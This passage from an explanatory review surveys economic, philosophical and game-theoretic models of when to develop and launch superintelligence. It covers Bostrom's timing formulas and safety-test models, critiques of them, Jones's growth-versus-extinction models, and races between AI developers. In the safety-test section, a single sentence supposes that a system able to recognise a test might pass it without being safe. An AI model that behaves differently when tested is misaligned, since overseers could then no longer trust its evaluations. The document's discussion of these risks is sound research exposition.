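The argument depends on who counts as badly off. One could argue that the young deserve priority because people who have lived seventy years have already had a full life, which would make the best date considerably later. Bostrom thinks people find this view plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people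 value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would accept a one-in-five risk to everyone else's.

### Safety tests

The models so far assume that developers know the risk. In another version, Bostrom supposes that the risk when general AI first becomes available could be any of seven equally likely values, which range from 1% to 99% and average 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time.

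By the first test, safety work has brought the average risk down to 40%. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy becomes a rule for when to launch based on the results so far, rather than a set date.

Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another they shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk, because developers stop waiting when a system keeps passing. The benefits are small in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, partly because he assumes crude tests. He also assumes that whoever is in charge will act on a failed test. A company with a rival close behind might not, and a system that could recognise a test might pass it without being safe.

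### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's most detailed model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, general AI doesn't exist yet, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, developers have built it but delay deploying it. They can now study the system itself and use it in their research, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first and then more slowly. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

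If general AI were available today, these rates would cut the risk roughly in half within sixteen months. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause is often exactly sixteen months. With a starting risk of 80%, it is a little over six years. These lengths recur in his tables because he assumes that safety work slows down at those points. His finding that the best pause is usually short therefore depends heavily on a timetable that he made up. The model can't show whether a late pause really improves safety more than an early one, because that depends on how safety research progresses.

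The model also gives a reason to hurry through the first phase. Suppose general AI is ten years away, the starting risk is 50%, and safety work until then reduces it by only 5% a year. If nobody can change the ten years, the best plan is to pause for sixteen months once general AI arrives, which brings the risk down to about 16%. If developers could have general AI immediately, it would be better to build it now and pause for the same sixteen months. The risk at launch would be about 26%, ten percentage points higher, but launching ten years sooner would avoid ten years of deaths.

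Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards general AI and be ready to slow down just before they deploy it. He adds that nobody can simply choose the date, that a badly run pause could backfire in many ways, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The advice is risky because the hurry is justified by the pause that follows it, and if rival developers have hurried too, none of them may be able to pause without falling behind.

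### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the attitude behind Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He is especially angry that Bostrom leaves out future generations after doing so much to persuade people that they matter. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation after spending dozens of pages on it. Bostrom's 2014 book already said that the person-affecting view favours speed, as a summary in *Superintelligence 27* shows, so the paper's conclusion is less of a reversal than it seems.

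Readers made similar complaints online, and Bostrom replied to several. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view and was worth examining separately. It is reasonable in philosophy to examine part of a view separately. He also conceded that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications. His conclusion makes this easier, because it states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

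In the same discussion, Bostrom pointed out that governments don't give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to foreigners. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. The reader argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily to the end.

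Even a little concern for the future changes the results a lot. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, this lengthens the best wait from nine years to nearly twenty and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Many living people also want their children and grandchildren to do well. Bostrom responds that old people who care about their grandchildren have a reason to prefer a later date, while young people who care about their parents have a reason to prefer an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. This response covers relatives who are already alive, but not the wish to have grandchildren one day or the wish that humanity should continue. A person-affecting view could count those wishes, since people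 alive now hold them, but Bostrom's version measures only the length and quality of lives.

### The dispute over footnote 21

In footnote 21 of the paper, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die at the launch. Some readers thought this undermined the whole argument. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it is arguably better than the first, since the survivors could have children and carry on.

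Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also has very unequal results, and many people dislike inequality in itself.

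He is right about the 97%, but the objection applies to his later models too. If safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year, the best launch date under the basic formula still carries a 32% chance of extinction, and few people would sacrifice a third of humanity to give the rest a longer life. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also weaker than he suggests, because a developer who knowingly launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

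Other readers objected that some outcomes could be worse than death. A superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in misery or servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for people as a successful one was good, the accepted risk in the basic formula would fall from 19% to about 9%.

### Consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits might be too much, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He doubts that they would. He has no survey data, but he expects most people would think it crazy to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000.

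In reply to an online reader who made a related point, Bostrom said that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that calculating the odds can help whoever decides. He expects the real decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so people can only try to influence it a little. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But unlike surgery on one patient, a launch would involve everyone at once, including people whose own best date was more than a decade later.

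### If superintelligence does not end ageing

Bostrom's models also assume that death rates fall as soon as an aligned superintelligence is launched. Elsewhere in the paper he doubts that AI just short of general AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Treatments that a superintelligence invented could face the same delays.

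A lag of this kind matters little in the basic formula. If everyone had to wait ten years after the launch for the treatments, the accepted risk would still be between 18% and 19%, because the people who lived long enough would gain so much. Even if superintelligence had only a 10% chance of ending ageing, and no benefit otherwise, the accepted risk would be about 15%. With a 3% discount rate, however, the same 10% chance reduces it to 2.5%. So people who doubt that ageing can be cured should favour a much longer delay if they value distant years of life less than present ones.

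People might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case fewer would die during a delay. In the scenario where general AI is already available, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from sixteen months to about six years if ordinary medicine cuts death rates to the level that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it is about fifteen years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress in medicine against ageing, or in freezing the dead for later revival, would justify a later date, but that the medicine has advanced slowly so far and hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

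### Whether delay harms the living

Some readers welcomed the paper's open acknowledgment that a pause could lead to deaths. One of them argued that delaying medical progress would gravely harm billions of people, and that someone who died because a government had blocked a cure would not care whether others called it a harm or a lost benefit. Another reader thought the difference mattered, arguing that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't harmed the patients who needed it, while a factory that gave people cancer has harmed them.

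A government that orders companies to stop developing AI is doing more than a person who retires. But regulators also hold back new drugs until someone has tested them, and people don't usually accuse them of killing the patients who die in the meantime, as long as the tests justified the delay.

The reader who welcomed the paper admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Bostrom's basic formula supports this. With safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 5%, a five-year delay lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from 1,330 years to about 1,200. With a starting risk of 50%, a nine-year delay raises it from 700 years to about 910.

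## Economic models of growth against catastrophe

Bostrom's formulas are mostly in years of life, while economists usually start from income and ask how large a chance of extinction people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends more on how much people would benefit from being richer than on how rich AI could make them.

### When to switch it off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. The 10% is very generous, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Jones describes the 1% as "completely made up". People can switch the AI off at any time, after which the danger ends and consumption (what the average person spends on goods and services) stays at the level it has reached.

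Let c be consumption, g the growth rate with AI and δ the yearly chance of extinction. Let u(c) be the wellbeing that a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). People should choose the T that makes

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible. Another year of AI costs δ × u(c), because people might lose everything they have. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. People should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

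u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk, the right side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the right side is 5, which is below today's 6, so they should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

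How long the value of a year of life takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. If wellbeing is logarithmic in consumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and the value of a year of life is a constant plus ln c, where c is consumption. That value rises by 4 when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

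Now suppose that wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. Wellbeing is then 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how fast wellbeing flattens as consumption rises. It is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for 7 − 1/c.

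| | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The result therefore depends mainly on the assumed value of γ. There are good reasons to distrust the logarithmic assumption. If the yearly risk were 0.5% instead of 1%, people with logarithmic wellbeing should run the AI for 140 years and accept about a 50% chance of extinction, while people with γ = 2 should run it for eleven years and accept a 5% chance. Jones also points out that people with logarithmic wellbeing should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

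### Why longer lives change the answer

In another version of the model, Jones assumes that the whole risk comes at once, when people first switch the AI on, and that incomes would otherwise keep growing at 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk that people should accept.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
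| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people are already near it. Longer life has no such ceiling, and Jones notes that extinction and ordinary death are "in the same units". He assumes a death rate of 1% a year and a discount rate of 1%, so a person can expect 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67 years. A person could accept a 25% chance of dying immediately in exchange and be no worse off, even without becoming richer.

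The expected medical benefits therefore matter much more than the growth rate. Jones's model shows that, for any γ of 2 or more, someone who thinks AI will make people rich but not much healthier should be very cautious. Someone should accept a lot more risk if they expect AI to double lifespans, for the same reason that Bostrom's formula allows a fairly early launch.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always make people more cautious. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The 91% is very sensitive to the discount rate Jones chose. After adding deaths and subtracting births, that rate comes to 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for eleven times as much. That ratio alone produces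 nearly all of the result, and a slightly higher discount rate would have given a far lower figure.

Jones admits two other limits of the model. It leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, which might be better. Like Bostrom's paper, it also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

Jones doesn't calculate how much harm a delay would do, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the 10% growth starts a year late, that incomes grow by 2% in the meantime, and that a person has forty years left. With logarithmic wellbeing, the delay is about as bad for that person as a 1% chance of immediate death. With γ = 2, it is about as bad as a 0.3% chance. If income were all that mattered, a year's delay would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the risk of extinction by more than the equivalent chance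 of death. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a blog post with almost the same title as Jones's paper, extends his model to pauses. Its author found in 2025 that an error in the code had hidden some cases where pausing is best.

### Paying with money instead of time

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks what safety is worth. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

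In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation ignores future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share of GDP to spend would be 29.5%.

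Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different guesses for the unknown quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best if, for example, the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money is only a fifth as effective as in the main example.

The result depends on how much spending improves safety, which is as uncertain as the productivity of safety research in Gan's model. Spending can replace delay only if more money speeds up safety research. If researchers mainly need time, or need to study systems that don't exist yet, even spending 15% of GDP would add little safety.

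### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's models, only AI can cause extinction, so a world without AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. Nuclear weapons, for instance, would remain if all progress stopped tomorrow.

In the simplest case, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has to pass through a stretch of development with a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe and is safe afterwards. If the stretch takes 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 39%. If humanity develops twice as fast, the stretch takes 50 years and the total chance is 22%. If humanity stops permanently halfway through, the yearly risk never ends, so the chance of catastrophe is 63% over the next 200 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

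Growth can also reduce risk by making people richer. As in Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still reduce the total risk, because people live through fewer dangerous years before they are rich enough to put safety first.

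Faster progress reduces risk less when the advances are themselves dangerous. Suppose the next big advance takes ten years at the present speed. Existing dangers add 0.02 to the total hazard over those years, and the advance adds 0.08. If the advance is equally dangerous at any speed, going faster is still slightly safer. But if its danger rises in proportion to speed, the safest speed is half the present one.

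| Speed | Hazard from existing dangers | Hazard from the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Present | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping all progress but a much weaker one against slowing AI, since a safest rate above zero can still be well below the present rate. Their case for acceleration also applies to speeding up all technologies equally, including vaccines and other protections, rather than to racing to build AI faster than everything else.

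The argument also needs the danger to fall later. In an early version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, danger came from consumption. Thorstad objects, according to a *Summary* of his paper, that the worst dangers plausibly come from technology, in which case the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. The later version lets danger depend on technology, but it still needs people to respond sensibly. In an online discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader pointed out that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that people may underestimate the danger if an AI's values become permanent before anyone realises that growth is making extinction more likely.

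A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised the objection that matters most for AI, which is that the present danger may be low and the coming peak very high. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1% now but will be 2% for the twenty years in which superintelligence arrives. The peak adds 0.4 to the total hazard, while a fifty-year wait beforehand adds only 0.05. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard of the peak by more than an eighth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning therefore favours getting through a dangerous period quickly, but it gives little reason to enter one sooner. A pause would be much safer before AI systems become very dangerous than after.

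### How slowly to adopt

None of these models lets people learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that people learn this simply as time passes, and they give an example of how slowly it could be best to adopt a technology. They start with a 20% chance that the new technology leads to a disaster, which would arrive after twenty years on average. Half of the industries using it would then be unable to give it up, and each of those would suffer yearly damage of one to five times its output. If no disaster happens, the estimated chance that one is still coming falls to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty.

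An industry should adopt the new technology when this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that a disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the industry cannot switch back, times everything it would lose afterwards. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

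By the same formula, the least dangerous industries should adopt the slower-growing technology after about eighteen years, but the faster-growing one after only nine. A more powerful technology should therefore spread sooner where it can do little damage and later where it can do the most. Private companies would not follow this order, because they ignore damage to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

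The figure of 60 years deserves little weight. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so when the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the present value of future losses shrinks by only 0.2% a year, and losses centuries away count almost fully. The model doesn't work if growth exceeds the discount rate, which rules out Jones's 10%. It also describes how industries adopt a technology, not how developers build one, and a laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence that no industry had adopted.

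If people can discover the technology's harms only by using it, as Gans assumes, adoption can be worthwhile even for pessimists. With the payoffs from the earlier two-period example (10 a period if the technology is safe, −30 if it is dangerous), people who could learn nothing should adopt it only if the chance of danger is below 25%. If they learn by using it and can switch it off after the first period, the limit rises to nearly 40%. If they learn by using it but can't switch it off, the limit is about 29%, and near that limit they should use it in only about two-fifths of the economy. The case for adoption therefore depends as much on whether people can switch the technology off as on how they learn about its dangers.

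In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise. A regulator first decides whether developers may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a restricted trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to allow or forbid a public release. They argue that a tax on expected harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each believes. Their scheme works for harms that a limited trial can reveal without causing a catastrophe.

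### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Each year, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down later. Both the company and its regulator may learn from the larger scale and from the passage of time, but the company knows at least as much as the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only some of the harm.

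Each year, the regulator in their model works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and sets that as the limit. The company may scale more slowly but not faster, and it pays no tax below the limit. The regulator raises the limit the following year if tests and research bring good news, and leaves it unchanged if they bring bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns and however much it likes risk. A company that likes risk more than society does will go below the limit only if it has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger or the prospect of learning something important soon, and society then gains from its caution too. If the company wants to go faster, the limit stops it. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by running the technology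 itself.

They also prove that the moving speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because a company that expects a regulator to give in can change its behaviour to get a better deal. The result still holds if extra time also lets researchers and governments make the technology safer.

The theorem doesn't determine where the limit should be. A regulator who thinks the danger is small would set a limit that hardly slowed anyone, while a very worried one might allow no growth for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. But a lack of harm so far is weak evidence about the risk of rare, enormous harms.

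The guarantee depends most on the assumption that the company likes risk more than society does but otherwise wants the same things. A developer seeking power over everyone else might slow down for reasons that don't benefit society, such as hiding what its systems can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and can stop anyone who exceeds the limit. Their model has only one company and no foreign rival beyond the regulator's reach.

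## Models of rivals in a race

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator can stop anyone who exceeds the speed limit, but no government can do that to developers in every country. A government that slows its own companies may therefore only change who builds general AI first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when rivals will hurry even though they would all prefer to go slower, and when they would hold back without being forced.

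### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

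Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.3. It would do so, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader can stay at 0.6, because the second team gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from the leader's victory and cannot do better by winning. The chance of disaster is then 40%.

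More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's head start is usually smaller. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads the next by 1/3 on average with two teams and by 1/6 with five. The table shows the model's average chance of disaster.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
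| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak drops most of its precautions because it has no other way to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same. But for two moderately hostile teams, learning the rival's strength as well as their own lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a leader with a big head start knows it can be careful and still win.

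If capabilities vary four times as widely, precautions have less effect on which team wins, and the risk for two fully informed teams with e = 1 falls from 67% to 23%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by the winner to share its profits, which would lower the risk by reducing e. The model's main weakness is that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do.

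### Racing when everyone expects to lose

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race even when they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Each company in their model divides its resources between speed and safety. When there are more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, the expected payoff from building it is negative, but they all continue. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that they continue because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part.

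In an invented example, winning is worth 10 to a company and a catastrophe is worth −30 to everyone. If two equally matched companies race, the risk of catastrophe is 40%, and each can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −9. If one drops out, the other still builds general AI, at a risk of 35%, and the company that left can expect −0.35 × 30 = −10.5. So both stay in, although each would get 0 if neither built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "cancellation effect" in a race between two countries. The harm from a catastrophe hardly affects either country's decision, because each would suffer it whichever country caused it.

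These results favour slowing down, though not by every method. A company that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, and a cautious government project could have the same effect. Limiting companies' resources always delays general AI, but when there are only a few companies it can make that AI more dangerous, because they would have spent some of those resources on safety.

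Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference a common rule could make. He starts from the AI Futures Project's example, in which three racing companies get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. A company that adopted the rule alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

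Gan assumes that the race takes 18 months and adjusts the companies' eagerness to win to match. More usefully, he finds that impatience and indifference to harm done to others explain only a small part of the hurry, and that the prize for coming first has to explain the rest. In his model, if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

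### When rivals can watch each other

Real companies can see some of what their rivals do and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each advance until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, so it ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the yearly hazard exceeds the percentage that another year of progress would add to its profits if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

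This result is reassuring for the companies but much less so for everyone else, because the companies care only about their profits and lose nothing else in a disaster. If another year of progress would add 30% to a company's profits, the company can keep going until the hazard reaches 0.3 a year, which is a 26% chance of disaster within a year.

Slow detection of a rival's stop makes the race worse. A company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and if that takes too long, both may race until disaster is certain. Distrust does even more damage. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each company fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, and news of a stop takes an average of two periods to arrive. If each puts the chance that its rival is sensible below about 9%, both always race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever.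 Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. These thresholds are low because racing in the example carries a 63% chance of disaster in each period.

Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets companies slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins only when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. Suppose that racing, compared with keeping level with safety, adds 20 percentage points to a company's yearly profit growth, and that a rival's racing takes away 15. If both race, each gains only five points. With a constant hazard once capability is ahead of safety, their theorem gives three outcomes:

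- If the hazard is below 0.05 a year, the companies cannot sustain pacing, because racing pays even when both do it.
- If it is between 0.05 and 0.20, both racing and pacing can last. Each company does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above 0.20, permanent racing breaks down, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

Companies can therefore pace themselves without a government, but only when the danger is large compared with their profits. A hazard of 0.04 a year would be terrible for humanity but too small to stop these companies. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a much lower level of danger.

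Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. A company can race with an internal AI system that nobody else knows about and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Information usually helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and they suggest letting outside evaluators track internal AI systems. Information does harm in the 2013 model because teams can use it to cut precautions but not to reward a rival's restraint. Even when companies can respond to what a rival does, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

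### The careless rival

The familiar political objection to delay is that if careful developers wait, someone worse will build general AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that he also dismissed a safety treaty between the United States and China as "fanciful".

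The objection is sound if the rival is more careless and would overtake the leader. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the risk from the leader's system from 30% to 20%, but that a rival's system would carry a 50% risk if it came first. The delay reduces the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. If people also think that a future under the rival would be worth half as much even if nothing went wrong, the delay is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 18%.

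A rival's chance of overtaking depends on the size of the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but it thinks China would need a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from methods that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Both figures are one group's judgment, and nobody has seen how fast Chinese companies would advance without American models to learn from. On these figures, the United States could gain about a year by slowing down alone, whereas the group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

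The estimate also suggests that slowing down is less risky than stopping. If China needs twelve months to make about six months' worth of American progress by itself, it advances at roughly half the American speed. An American industry that slowed to half speed might stay ahead for much longer than a year, because copying can bring a rival close to the leader but not past it. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This argument fails if China responds by spending far more on its own research.

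Going faster may not protect the American lead. American companies can't yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities development while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Chip controls might extend that lead further.

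### If nobody can control the prize

Racing makes sense only if the winner can use what it wins. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose two countries each get 6 if both pause, a safe victory gives the winner 10 and the loser 2, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Each country's best choice then depends on the risk of catastrophe.

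| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Best response to a rival that pauses | Best response to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Race (8 against 6) | Race (3 against 1.6) |
| 50% | 70% | Pause (6 against 5) | Race (1.8 against 1) |
| 80% | 95% | Pause (6 against 2) | Pause (0.4 against 0.3) |

Only the top row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, each country wants to pause if it can be sure that the other will, so inspections and trust could be enough to get both to pause. In the bottom row, a country should pause even if its rival races, although pausing alone would not save it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own risk estimates and see how the result changes.

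Losing might also be less terrible than Aschenbrenner fears. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that general AI would not let a country safely destroy another's nuclear weapons. The attacker could never test such a complicated strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. A country that came second could therefore still deter an invasion. If Fearon is right, e in the 2013 model is well below 1 for nuclear powers, so they can be more cautious, while countries without nuclear weapons have more reason to worry about losing.

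Belief in a race can also produce one, much as fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic project in the Second World War. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do. A government might attack a rival's AI project because it wrongly expects the project to make its own nuclear weapons useless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Each side then knows less about the other and has more reason to assume the worst. But these dangers don't justify ignoring a real race. American and Chinese companies do compete, and they would still compete if one side stopped calling it a race.

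### Racing towards clarity

In the Kreps and Brundage collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes an unusual case for developing general AI quickly. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before it arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. States then tend to treat even defensive preparations as threats. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI because progress is mostly hidden in code and data, whereas missiles can be counted.

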